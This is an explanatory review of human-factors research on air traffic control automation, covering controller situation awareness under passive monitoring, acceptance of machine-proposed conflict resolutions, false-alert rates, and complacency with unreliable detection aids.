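Controllers who had to accept and hand over aircraft while searching for conflicts found the conflicts almost a minute sooner than controllers who only searched. They also answered questions about the traffic faster. One explanation is that accepting an aircraft makes the controller look at it, hear from its pilot and register where it is going. This routine task may therefore help controllers stay aware of the traffic, even though it looks like an obvious one to automate. The kind of extra task seems to matter more than the amount, since controllers who were given extra decisions instead of routine tasks were again slow to answer the awareness questions.

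Edwards and colleagues offer a second explanation that would make the result harmless. Controllers with time to spare often let a situation develop before committing themselves, because some apparent conflicts resolve on their own. Those with nothing else to do may have seen the conflicts just as early but waited longer before pressing the key. The study can't separate these explanations. Only the condition with routine tasks differed significantly from the rest, and controllers who did all three jobs were not significantly faster than those who only searched, so the study also doesn't show that more automation always means slower detection.

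### Watching without control

In other experiments, controllers monitored the traffic but had no authority to act on it. The background to these experiments was Free Flight, a 1990s plan for pilots to choose their own routes and keep their aircraft apart, while controllers watched and stepped in only in emergencies.

Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman, a co-creator of the four-stage model, tested this role in *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management* (2001). Accounts differ on whether 14 or 18 certified controllers took part. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a research summary of the experiment, describes its design and results. Each controller worked simulated traffic under four conditions, with or without control and with an average of 11 or 17 aircraft. Controllers detected potential conflicts and resolved them by giving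 instructions when they had control, but only clicked a button to report what they had noticed when they did not. The experimenters used the same traffic in both roles to keep the conflicts equally difficult, but rotated the sector and changed the call signs.

Controllers flagged potential conflicts an average of 251 seconds ahead when they had control and 197 seconds ahead when they only monitored. Monitoring delayed detection by 118 seconds in busy scenarios but not in moderate traffic. Controllers also remembered aircraft altitudes somewhat better when they had control (17 per cent correct, compared with 6 per cent), though this difference was only marginal. Monitoring did not reduce their workload.

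Two minutes is a long time in this work, about as much warning as a short-term conflict alert gives. But in the busy scenarios controllers missed 65 per cent of the potential conflicts, compared with 15 per cent in moderate traffic, so the two-minute figure is based on the minority they noticed. It also comes from unfamiliar traffic without fixed routes, where experience might have helped. Controllers missed about as many conflicts with active control as without it, which makes the high miss rate an argument for a detection aid.

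Willems and Truitt (1999) ran an earlier experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reported in *Implications of reduced involvement in en route air traffic control*. Controllers worked four half-hour scenarios, actively or as monitors, while the researchers measured their eye movements, workload and situation awareness. Awareness was lower when they monitored, and fell further as traffic grew. The controllers felt less busy but did not notice any loss of awareness. Because they can't correct for a loss they don't notice, this is a problem for the adaptable automation that the National Research Council's panel recommended.

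In these two experiments the controllers still had to find the conflicts themselves. Extending the findings on passive monitoring to automated detection therefore requires a reason to expect the same effect. The usual reason comes from Endsley and Kiris (1995), *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, then made the system fail. After the failure, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

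Endsley and Kiris considered several possible causes, including lapses of attention, too much trust in the program and poorer feedback from it. They concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, since people take in less when they are given an answer than when they work one out. If that is right, a clearer display or a reminder to stay alert would not be enough, and the operator would need to keep doing some of the thinking. The task was not air traffic control, though, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in a radar room.

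*Automated decision aids in future air traffic management* (Metzger, 2001) is a doctoral thesis based on three simulations with professional controllers. An aid that detected conflicts improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload as long as it was reliable, but they did better without it once it became unreliable.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of the reasoning behind these experiments comes from *Ironies of Automation*, a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, and she described a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate and gains two new jobs, watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

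Taking over requires skill, and skills fade without use. When the automatic controls can't cope, the operator needs more skill than usual because the plant is behaving abnormally. The operator also needs to know the current situation. People who are in control keep an up-to-date mental picture of it, made up of predictions and decisions they have already worked out rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once must act on very little information.

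Watching the machine is no easier, because people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the machine, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. If the computer also makes decisions faster and on more information than a person can, the operator can't check them as they are made and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She ended by arguing that the automated systems that need human intervention least often may need the greatest investment in operator training.

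Of Bainbridge's points, the experiments best support the one about the running picture. Controllers who had not been following the traffic could still resolve a single conflict, usually within a minute, but they seem to have planned less. A pair of converging aircraft takes much less time to understand than a whole sector. Bainbridge also wrote that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. The results from Edwards and colleagues are close to this if their first explanation is right, that controllers were slower to find conflicts without the routine handovers.

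Bainbridge's point about attention has less support. In NASA's hour-long runs, controllers who waited for the software to detect conflicts did not slow down relative to those who did everything themselves, as they might have if waiting had dulled their attention. If anything, the manual work seems to have tired the controllers who did it. But the blank screen lit up whenever a conflict appeared, which is the sort of alarm Bainbridge prescribed, so the experiment mostly tested that remedy rather than her warning about attention.

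None of these studies tests whether skill fades. NASA's participants had spent about 25 years detecting conflicts by eye, and a few days in a simulator could not have eroded that skill. Bainbridge raised this concern about the industrial plants of her time, where former manual operators monitored the automation and the next generation would not have their skills. The experiments don't show whether a controller trained with automatic detection from the first day would do much worse with a conflict that suddenly appeared on a screen, or would learn some other way of keeping track of traffic.

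*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, objects that specialists tend to treat variation in human performance as a fault to control, although few of their own solutions would work without it. This objection is relevant to the NASA results, where response times varied widely when controllers did their own detecting. A designer who wanted consistency would probably prefer automatic detection, which produced less varied times, but the screen recordings suggest that some of the variation came from controllers planning.

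### Which tasks controllers wanted back

In Bainbridge's account, the operator gets the tasks left over after automation. Researchers in an earlier NASA simulation asked controllers which tasks they would have chosen. *Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment*, by Homola, Martin and colleagues, describes four three-hour runs with storms, arrival schedules to meet and two to three times the normal traffic, sometimes with more than 60 aircraft in a sector. Six current front-line managers and four recently retired controllers staffed eight sectors.

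The automation detected all conflicts. If a conflict was more than three minutes away, it sent a resolution straight to the aircraft, as long as the resolution required a turn of no more than 60 degrees, an altitude change of less than 2,200 feet and a speed change of no more than 50 knots. It passed anything larger to the controller. If a conflict was less than three minutes away, it turned one or both aircraft by itself. The controllers supervised, routed flights around storms, kept arrivals on schedule and put aircraft back on their routes after these emergency turns.

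The controllers liked the arrangement, rating their role 4.3 out of 5 for acceptability. They also said that spotting imminent conflicts without the automation would have been "almost impossible", which is plausible because 60 aircraft make 1,770 pairs. At that density, handing detection back to controllers is not a workable way to maintain their awareness. The controllers still sent 69 per cent of the 7,296 instructions that went to aircraft. Only 8 per cent of the instructions they sent were purely to avoid conflicts, and most dealt with schedules, weather and rejoining routes.

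After each run, the researchers asked the controllers how heavy their workload had been. In 33 of 46 replies, controllers said it was low, and then said which automated tasks, if any, they would have liked to do themselves. They named none in 16 of the 33. In the rest, they most often wanted to control climbs and descents, followed by resolving short-term conflicts. In the 13 replies where controllers said their workload was heavy, the additional tasks they most often wanted to hand over were putting aircraft back on their routes, and then rerouting for weather and schedules.

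The controllers wanted back the tasks that the automation had struggled with. Climbing and descending aircraft are harder to predict, and they were involved in 25 per cent of the conflicts that the software found early, but 63 per cent of those it found with less than three minutes to go and 69 per cent of the 42 losses of separation. Some controllers complained that the automatic emergency turns came at the wrong moment or caused further conflicts, and wanted to be able to switch that function off. The controllers' preferences may therefore reflect the quality of this particular software more than which tasks belong to people, and could well have been different if the software had predicted climbs better.

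The questionnaire was also limited because controllers who reported a low load said only what they would take back, and those who reported a high load said only what they would give away, so nobody had to choose between the two. Homola and colleagues report that after the study NASA added a function that returns aircraft to their routes automatically. This was the relief controllers had requested most often, but given the 2015 experiments, it seems worth checking what else a controller learns from a routine task before automating it.

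## When do controllers accept a resolution the machine proposes?

An advisory system saves effort only if controllers accept its proposals. Controllers rejected several earlier conflict-resolution tools or used them in ways the designers had not intended. Some of those tools made poor predictions, which is a good reason to reject them. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) examines another possible reason, that the proposed manoeuvre was sound but not the one the controller would have chosen.

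EUROCONTROL had already tried to avoid this mismatch with its CORA tool, which offered controllers a ranked list of resolutions based on methods they commonly use. In small trials, controllers liked the tool overall but spent a lot of time searching the list for a resolution they preferred. Preferences also differed by centre. Controllers in Lisbon tended to turn aircraft, while those in Malmö tended to change their levels.

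### Two safe answers to one conflict

Turning B 10 degrees left at minute 0 takes it 8 miles behind A, and turning A 10 degrees left at the same moment takes it 8 miles in front of B. Both manoeuvres are safe and leave the same separation, so the choice depends on other factors, such as where each aircraft is going next or the controller's habits.

In *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015) gave a very similar conflict to nine Swedish trainees and five experienced controllers. Two aircraft at the same level and speed were crossing at right angles and would collide if nobody acted. Each participant saw this conflict four times, mirrored and mixed with other scenarios to make it hard to recognise.

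Nearly all participants solved the conflict by turning an aircraft, but they disagreed about which one. Eight of the 14 moved one aircraft in two of their four attempts and the other aircraft in the remaining two. Participants were more consistent about whether to pass behind or in front. In at least three of their four attempts, seven turned the aircraft they had chosen behind the other, and four turned it in front. One participant who liked to pass behind said that it "feels safer" and makes later adjustments easier. Some preferred to turn both aircraft a little, which they considered fairer.

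Controllers also differ in how much room they leave between aircraft. Guleria (2024), in *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, recorded eight experienced controllers resolving crossing conflicts in a simulated Singapore sector. Their average separations ranged from 7.7 to 9.6 miles, and their average turns from 11 to 36 degrees. Seven usually moved the aircraft that was further from the crossing point, while the eighth moved the nearer one in 323 of 571 conflicts. Personal style may not explain all of this variation, because the two controllers who made the largest turns were also the only two who knew the airspace, and they worked several times as many conflicts as the others. All eight would probably still consider it tight to turn B by 5 degrees and pass A at 5.4 miles.

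### Replaying controllers' own solutions

MUFASA, a SESAR project described in Westin's thesis, tested whether controllers would accept advice from software that resolved conflicts exactly as they did. No such software existed, so the researchers simulated it. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland first worked a series of two-minute scenarios by hand, using turns and speed changes. In the fourth week, they worked the same traffic with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advisories repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half repeated a colleague's different but workable solution.

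The researchers rotated the scenarios and renamed the entry and exit points to disguise the repeats. Controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory. The researchers had told them that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way.

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
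|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant, so conformance, meaning how closely an advisory matches what the controller receiving it would have done, seems to matter. But the experiment may exaggerate the effect. Westin acknowledges that the geometry of each conflict favoured some solutions over others. If most controllers picked the better solution when working by hand, a colleague's contrasting solution would often be worse, and some controllers may have rejected it for that reason.

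Traffic complexity had almost as large an effect as conformance. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of advisories in the more complex scenarios and 57.0 per cent in the simpler ones. Westin suggests this is because controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate what they accepted. Some controllers also said they felt "driven" by the display when they were busy.

The researchers also varied what happened if the controller did nothing for 15 seconds. In some runs the advisory lapsed (level 5 on Sheridan's scale), and in others the system carried it out (level 6). This made no detectable difference, but controllers seldom let the time run out, so the result is weak evidence about controllers who are too busy to respond.

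### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

By Westin's count, controllers rejected 64 of the 256 advisories that repeated their own solutions. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, gives the number as 61. In that project, Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined three possible explanations for the rejections with the Swedish trainees and controllers (*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*).

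Controllers might reject a machine's resolution because they are prejudiced against machines. In a test of this, five experienced controllers received advisories labeled as coming from either another controller or automation. They accepted 19 of 20, too many for acceptance rates to reveal a difference between the two sources. In a questionnaire, they rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. This suggests a mild preference for human advice that was not strong enough to change their decisions.

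Another was that controllers could not see the reasoning behind an advisory. The nine trainees used two versions of a diagram showing which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict. They found the more detailed version easier to understand but accepted the same share of advisories with both. They accepted 14 of the 18 advisories that matched their own style and 12 of the 18 that did not. This difference is in the same direction as the one in MUFASA, but it is not statistically significant.

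Inconsistency seems the most likely explanation. A controller who turns aircraft A one day and aircraft B another will sometimes disagree with a replay of either choice. If anything, the three-quarters acceptance rate is surprisingly high. The researchers also say that some of MUFASA's "own" solutions were averages of several attempts, so a few may have matched nothing the controller had done.

### Learning a controller's habits

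A working system would need a model of the controller's habits. It could not replay old solutions, because it would have to propose manoeuvres for traffic the controller had never seen. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* reviews 16 papers on how to build such a model and whether it helps.

Most developers use supervised learning to predict one controller's choices, often one after another: which aircraft to move, when to start, and how far to turn it. Others use reinforcement learning and reward the system for resolving conflicts in a similar way to the controller. Inconsistent controllers are a problem for both methods. In one experiment, a neural network predicted the choices of consistent people better than those of inconsistent ones. Other researchers clustered a controller's solutions by similarity to separate the main strategy from occasional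 departures. In a test where they told one person to switch between three strategies, the software identified all three.

Several of the reviewed studies suggest that experienced controllers are more consistent, which would make them easier to model and perhaps less likely to accept anyone else's solution. Guleria compared two controllers in detail. One was very consistent and accepted the other's solution only when it looked identical to their own. The other had less radar experience and sometimes adopted a colleague's solution because it seemed more efficient. Two people are too few to show that experience caused the difference.

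Results also depend on who takes part. In one study, undergraduates with three hours of training resolved 72 per cent of conflicts by changing levels, 19 per cent by changing speeds and 9 per cent by turning aircraft. The survey concludes that experiments with students are often not meaningful here, because professionals behave so differently. The students' use of speed is unusual, since controllers rarely resolve conflicts that way. But their preference for level changes is less odd than the survey implies, because two of the survey's studies of professionals found the same preference. The survey's warning also applies to the neural network experiment, in which all 12 participants were novices.

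Models trained on individual controllers need a lot of data. Guleria recorded more than 570 conflicts from each of the two controllers to train models that could only propose turns. Models that also proposed changes of level and speed would need more. A centre with several hundred controllers could hardly collect that much data from each one in a simulator, and recordings of real traffic often do not show why a controller turned an aircraft.

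### Personal, group and optimised advice

MAHALO, the successor to MUFASA, used machine learning to generate some of its advisories and compared personalized advice with two alternatives. Westin, Borst and colleagues report the results in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Thirty-four controllers took part, but two people's data were lost, so the analysis covered 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The Italian group averaged 21 years of experience and the Swedish group 16.5, compared with 2.5 for the MUFASA group at Shannon.

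Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand, made up of six scenarios repeated six times. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advisory:

- Personal advisories followed the individual controller's habits. There was too little data to train a reliable model for each person, so the researchers built the personal models from patterns they found in the recordings, with only six samples to go on for each.
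- Group advisories came from a neural network trained on all the controllers' solutions, 720 for the Italian experiment and 1,296 for the Swedish one.
- Optimised advisories came from a reinforcement learning system that ignored the controllers' habits and tried to keep aircraft separated with as little deviation from their routes as possible.

They combined each of these with three levels of transparency, meaning how far the system shows the basis, limits and aims of its output. At the lowest level, controllers saw only a line marking the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The highest level added a short text explaining the solution and giving its target separation.

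Four to six weeks after the first session, the controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine tasks and proposed a turn to resolve each conflict. They worked two of the earlier scenarios nine times each, once for each combination of advice and transparency. They could accept the turn, adjust its size, reverse its direction or change the aircraft's flight level instead. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advisory outright and move the other aircraft.

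In MUFASA the controllers' own solutions had come out ahead on every measure, but the MAHALO results varied by country and scenario.

| Experiment and crossing angle | Separation the optimised advisory aimed for | Controllers' agreement with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | 6.6 miles | Higher for optimised than for personal or group |
| Italy, 134 degrees | 7.7 miles | No overall difference |
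| Sweden, 68 degrees | 10.7 miles | Higher for personal and optimised than for group |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | 10.5 miles | Higher for personal and group than for optimised |

Part of the explanation is that "optimised" meant different things in the two countries. The Italian version proposed a small turn early and left a fairly tight gap between aircraft. The Swedish version waited longer than most controllers would have and left a much wider gap, because the researchers had given the learning system different options. Which solution a system ranks as best depends on such settings, so neither result shows how controllers respond to optimised advice in general.

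A more basic problem was that the personal model evidently failed to capture what many controllers would do. In the first Italian scenario, controllers who saw only the proposed heading rated the personal advisories as less like their own solutions than the optimised ones. Most controllers had varied their choice of aircraft, direction and margin during the first session, and six attempts are too few to find a stable pattern in those choices. MAHALO therefore shows how hard good personal advice is to produce, but is a weak test of whether such advice would work.

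### Separation distance and transparency

An advisory's target separation was a better predictor of controllers' reactions. Westin and colleagues split the controllers at each site in half by how close their usual separation was to that of the optimised advisory. The closer half generally responded better. In the second Italian scenario, with the full explanation displayed, the typical controller in the closer half left the planned separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the other half changed it by 2.6 miles.

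This analysis made many comparisons between small groups. Seven measures, three levels of transparency and four combinations of site and scenario allowed 84 possible tests. Eleven showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about four, and ten of those favoured the closer half. The pattern is probably real, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Transparency had no significant main effect on any measure. The researchers had expected it to make controllers more favourable, but responses were slightly less favourable with greater transparency. They attribute this to the text giving the system's exact target separation, which made it easier for controllers to notice that they would have chosen a different figure. In the second Italian scenario, agreement with personal and optimised advice fell as transparency increased, while agreement with group advice rose.

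An explanation should help controllers reject advice that does not suit the situation as well as accept advice that does, so a fall in acceptance does not necessarily mean that transparency has failed. MAHALO tested only one kind of explanation content, mostly about separation, so it does not settle what explanations should contain.

In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) drew 20 design guidelines from the project. They conclude that transparency is not required "as long as the system is doing the right thing", but a controller may need the explanation to find out whether it is. One of their guidelines is that controllers are more likely to accept personalised recommendations. MUFASA supports this, but the first Italian scenario in their own project had the opposite result. Their suggestion to personalise the target separation has better support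 and is much easier to carry out, because a controller could set a preferred distance, such as 8 miles, and the system would need no recordings.

### The case for and against personal advice

The main argument for personalisation is that rejected advice wastes effort, because the controller has spent time evaluating it and still has to resolve the conflict. Familiar advice should also be quicker to check, and the controllers at Shannon did respond a second faster to their own solutions. The evidence that personalisation lowers workload is weaker. In MAHALO, the type of advice affected workload ratings in only one of the four combinations of site and scenario. Ratings there rose as the advice became less personal, but no two types of advice differed significantly.

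Guleria's work further supports the finding that controllers are more likely to accept a resolution that matches their own strategy. They chose matching solutions in more than 70 per cent of scenarios.

But Westin and colleagues concede that conformance does not measure the quality of a decision and may just reproduce human errors. It can also reduce efficiency. For A and B, a system modelled on the Singapore controller who averaged 7.7 miles would turn B about 9 degrees, and one modelled on the controller who averaged 9.6 miles would turn it about 13. An optimiser that counted only delay would turn it about 5. The wider turns use more fuel and time, though some of the extra margin is useful because forecasts can be wrong.

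Personalized advice is also a poor second opinion to the extent that it matches what the controller would have done anyway. If a controller habitually overlooks how a turn will affect the next sector, a model trained on that controller's decisions will probably propose turns with the same problem. An independent system might propose something the controller had not considered, and the less experienced of Guleria's two controllers sometimes preferred a colleague's solution.

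When controllers take over a sector at a shift change, they need to understand what the previous controller was doing. Westin and colleagues point out that standard procedures make this easier, and that personalised tools could make it harder for controllers to take over from and supervise one another. Regulators would also have to approve a system that behaves differently for each user, and perhaps from month to month if it keeps learning.

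Some researchers propose a compromise. In a later study that the survey describes, Guleria and colleagues generated a range of solutions between the controller's usual choice and the most efficient one. They gave each solution a score C for conformance and a score E for efficiency, and chose the one with the highest weighted sum, which one can write as

wC + (1 − w)E

where w, between 0 and 1, sets how much conformance counts. Controllers liked the fully personal advice best and the balanced advice almost as much, while the purely efficient advice was less popular. This suggests that a system could gain some efficiency without losing much acceptance.

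Westin, Borst and Hilburn would go further and change the advice over time. The system would start with familiar solutions to win controllers' trust, then gradually introduce better ones to train them. None of these studies tested this over months of use. The approach would also use trust earned by agreeing with controllers to persuade them to accept different advice, so they should at least know that the advice is changing.

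### Acceptance and correct use

A high acceptance rate is good only if the advice is good. Suppose that one advisory in 50 is unsafe. A controller who accepts all 50 causes a loss of separation, while one who rejects the unsafe advisory and five sound ones avoids it with an acceptance rate of 88 per cent.

The experienced Swedish controllers accepted 95 per cent of advisories, but two said they had accepted some they disagreed with. One explained that they "had no reason to distrust them". That trust was justified in this experiment, because every advisory solved the conflict. Every advisory in MUFASA did too, so its acceptance rates mostly measure controllers' preferences and cannot show whether they would have noticed a bad manoeuvre.

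CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, an EU summary of MAHALO, reports that controllers were less enthusiastic about accepting and acting on every proposal without inspecting it first. That reluctance is appropriate when a system is sometimes wrong, but personalisation could weaken it. Westin warns that matching the controller's style can raise acceptance and trust regardless of how reliable the system is. If a personalised system proposed an unsafe turn because its wind data were wrong, the turn would probably still involve the aircraft and direction the controller usually chooses, which might make the error harder to spot.

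## What happens when the machine is wrong?

Software that looks for conflicts can miss one, or it can raise a false alert for two aircraft that would have passed safely. Software that also proposes manoeuvres can propose a bad one. The controller needs a different defence against each error.

When the software misses a conflict, the controller gets no alert to react to. For example, if the software's predicted speed for aircraft B is 10 per cent too low, it predicts a gap of almost 6 miles between A and B and gives no alert, even though the two aircraft are heading for a gap of 2.8 miles. A false alert comes from the opposite error, when B really is flying that slowly but the software lacks this information. The controller then spends a few seconds checking the pair or turns an aircraft unnecessarily.

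A bad advisory may be unsafe or merely poor. Turning B left by 5 degrees at minute 0 should leave 5.4 miles between the aircraft, but if a tailwind makes B fly 5 per cent faster than forecast, the gap shrinks to 4.1 miles and they lose separation. The 10-degree turn would still leave 6.8 miles. An advisory can also resolve the conflict between A and B by sending B towards a third aircraft, and a controller who checks only the gap between A and B would see that gap widen as expected. A poor advisory keeps everyone apart but wastes fuel or delivers B to the next sector in the wrong place.

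In each of these examples, the program calculates correctly from incorrect wind data or incomplete traffic data. Nothing has malfunctioned, so the program reports no fault and the controller gets no warning.

### Trading misses against false alerts

Signal detection theory describes how any detector, human or machine, separates events from non-events when the evidence is uncertain. For each pair of aircraft, the software calculates a score, such as how far the predicted gap falls below a safe distance. Pairs in conflict tend to score high and other pairs low, but the predictions contain errors, so the two groups' scores overlap. The designer sets a threshold, and the software raises an alert for every pair that scores above it.

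Two rates describe the result. The hit rate H is the share of real conflicts that cause an alert, and the false-alert rate F is the share of safe pairs that do. Raising the threshold lowers both. If the scores in each group follow a normal curve with the same spread, the distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A larger d′ means a better detector, and moving the threshold leaves it unchanged.

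If 20 of 1,000 pairs of aircraft are in conflict, an aid that catches 95 per cent of the conflicts and raises a false alert for 5 per cent of the other pairs will produce 19 true alerts and 49 false ones. Only 28 per cent of its alerts are true. Its d′ is 3.29. The table shows the same aid with two other thresholds, and a better aid.

| | Conflicts missed, out of 20 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
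|---|---|---|---|
| Same aid, high threshold | 3.4 | 10 | 63% |
| Same aid, original threshold | 1 | 49 | 28% |
| Same aid, low threshold | 0.2 | 164 | 11% |
| Better aid (d′ = 3.97) | 1 | 10 | 66% |

The better aid has a false-alert rate of 1 per cent and still catches 95 per cent of conflicts. Improving the original aid this much would require better predictions, for example from more accurate wind data or from knowing the level at which a climbing pilot intends to stop, because adjusting the threshold could not achieve it.

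Which threshold is best depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alert. If p is the share of pairs in conflict, and C(miss) and C(false) are the costs of the two errors, the software should raise an alert when the score is at least

((1 − p) / p) × (C(false) / C(miss))

times as likely to come from a conflict as from a safe pair. With 49 safe pairs for every conflict, the original threshold is right if a miss is 49 times as harmful as a false alert. The high threshold suits a ratio of about 5, and the low one a ratio of about 460. A collision is obviously worse than 460 unnecessary glances at the screen, but most misses do not end in collisions, because the controller, the short-term alert and TCAS may still catch the conflict. The formula also treats the cost of a false alert as fixed, and it may rise if controllers stop believing the alerts.

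### Why most alerts can be false

The share of true alerts depends on how common conflicts are as well as on the quality of the aid:

pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

If only 2 pairs in 1,000 are in conflict, even the better aid raises about 10 false alerts for every 2 true ones. A controller who finds that five out of six alerts are false could reasonably think the aid is bad, even though it classifies 99 per cent of pairs correctly.

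Figures from working systems are in the range this arithmetic suggests. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts in American en-route centres, and 44 per cent in the facilities that handle traffic near airports, were nuisance alerts. The estimate was based on how long the alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded. For warnings that an aircraft was too low, the en-route figure was 91 per cent. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts from five American centres and classed 47 per cent of the alerts as false. The 62 and 47 per cent figures need not contradict each other, since an alert can be a nuisance without being false if the controller is already dealing with the pair of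 aircraft.

A much worse case comes from West Africa, where one upper-airspace system produced 315 short-term conflict alerts in 11 months, roughly one a day. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed the alerts and judged 313 to be false. A controller who ignored every alert would have been wrong twice in almost a year. Technical problems contributed to the false alerts, so the rarity of conflicts doesn't fully explain them, and a better threshold alone would probably not have fixed the problem.

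### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means acting when the machine alerts, and reliance means not checking while it stays silent. In the simplest account, false alerts reduce compliance because the operator learns that alerts are often false and responds late or not at all. This is the "cry wolf" effect. Misses reduce reliance because the operator learns that the machine can miss a conflict and goes back to scanning. Scanning protects against the next miss but uses up the time the aid was supposed to save.

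The American radar data do not support the first half of this account. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. This may be because controllers often acted before the alert sounded. If they had usually found the conflict themselves, the alert was a backup and its errors did little harm. The result is reassuring for short-term alerts as controllers used them then, but five centres allow only a rough comparison. The result also may not apply to a tool that controllers depend on to find conflicts.

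Some evidence suggests that misses do more harm than false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, found that an alert with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a concurrent task. They concluded that designers are justified in accepting more false alarms. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, compared how the two kinds of error affected air traffic controllers. Performance on the main task fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. It was worse with an aid prone to misses than with one prone to false alerts, but the difference was marginal.

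In an experiment with 32 undergraduates, however, false alarms hurt overall performance more than misses did. False alarms also reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses appeared to reduce only reliance. This makes sense if people judge a machine partly by the errors they notice. False alarms are conspicuous, but a person may never find out about a miss. Someone who decides that the machine is generally bad will also stop trusting it when it gives no alarm. Pairing each type of error with one kind of damage is therefore a useful first approximation, and the four-to-one ratio is better read as one workable setting than as a rule for radar rooms.

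Complying with an advisory means carrying out the proposed manoeuvre. Automation bias is the habit of letting a machine's output replace one's own search and judgement. It leads to errors of omission, where the operator does nothing because no alert appeared, and errors of commission, where the operator follows wrong advice. Complacency contributes to both, since an operator who has stopped checking will not notice that an alert is missing or that the advice is wrong.

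### What a human check is worth

Suppose that the software misses 5 per cent of conflicts and that a controller, scanning independently, misses 10 per cent. Together they miss

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

or 0.5 per cent. Out of 1,000 conflicts, the software misses 50 and the controller finds 45 of those. If the controller stops looking because the software is nearly always right, all 50 get through and the pair misses 5 per cent, ten times as many.

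The figure of 0.5 per cent assumes that the software and the controller err independently, which they seldom do. Conflicts that are hard for software are often hard for people too, for instance because neither can predict exactly how fast an aircraft will climb. Suppose that one conflict in ten is hard. The software misses 32 per cent of the hard conflicts and 2 per cent of the easy ones, while the controller misses 46 per cent of the hard ones and 6 per cent of the easy ones. Their overall miss rates are still 5 and 10 per cent, but they now both miss about 1.6 per cent of conflicts, three times the independent figure, even though the controller is searching as carefully as before. Shared data have the same effect. If a faulty transponder reports the wrong height, two aircraft at the same level can appear to be at different levels to both the software and the controller.

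The aid can also change how the controller searches. *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues, 2014) tries to explain losses of separation that occurred over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 although the detection tool had worked as designed. It suggests that time spent examining the tool's candidates may leave controllers less time for their own search. At ten seconds per alert, the first aid in the example would take up more than 11 minutes with its 68 alerts, and the better aid less than five minutes with its 29. False alerts may therefore cause misses even if the controller takes every one seriously.

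All this assumes that the controller acts whenever either the controller or the machine finds a conflict. If the controller instead waits for an alert and acts only after agreeing with it, both have to detect the conflict, and the pair misses 14.5 per cent of conflicts, more than either would miss alone. Requiring agreement is therefore the wrong arrangement for finding conflicts, although it would spare some aircraft unnecessary turns. It is the right arrangement for proposed manoeuvres, because a bad turn should have to pass two checks.

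An aid can be worth having even if nobody checks it. In this example, a controller working alone misses 10 per cent of conflicts, while one who trusts the aid completely misses 5 per cent. In the passive monitoring experiment described earlier, controllers missed 65 per cent of potential conflicts in busy traffic. If that were typical, a controller's independent search would catch only about a third of the conflicts the software missed. The human check is most useful in moderate traffic, when the controller has time to make it.

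### Controllers with failing aids

In several experiments, controllers used an aid that was sometimes wrong. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested a conflict-detection aid with experienced controllers in simulated Free Flight. As in Metzger's thesis, the aid helped when it was reliable. In a second experiment, the aid was imperfect, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

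The finding fits complacency but is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. The study used 20 controllers, and the difference between manual and aided detection was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). But the controllers always used the unreliable aid last, when practice should have made them better, so the order may have hidden part of the effect.

Such a result also doesn't show whether the aid reduces safety overall. The experimenters looked at a conflict on which the aid failed, where a controller who relies on it is bound to do worse than one who is searching. The overall effect depends on how often such conflicts occur. In the example above, a controller who relied completely on the software would miss all 50 conflicts that it failed to detect, while a controller working alone would find 45 of them. But the controller working alone would miss 95 of the 950 conflicts that the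 software found.

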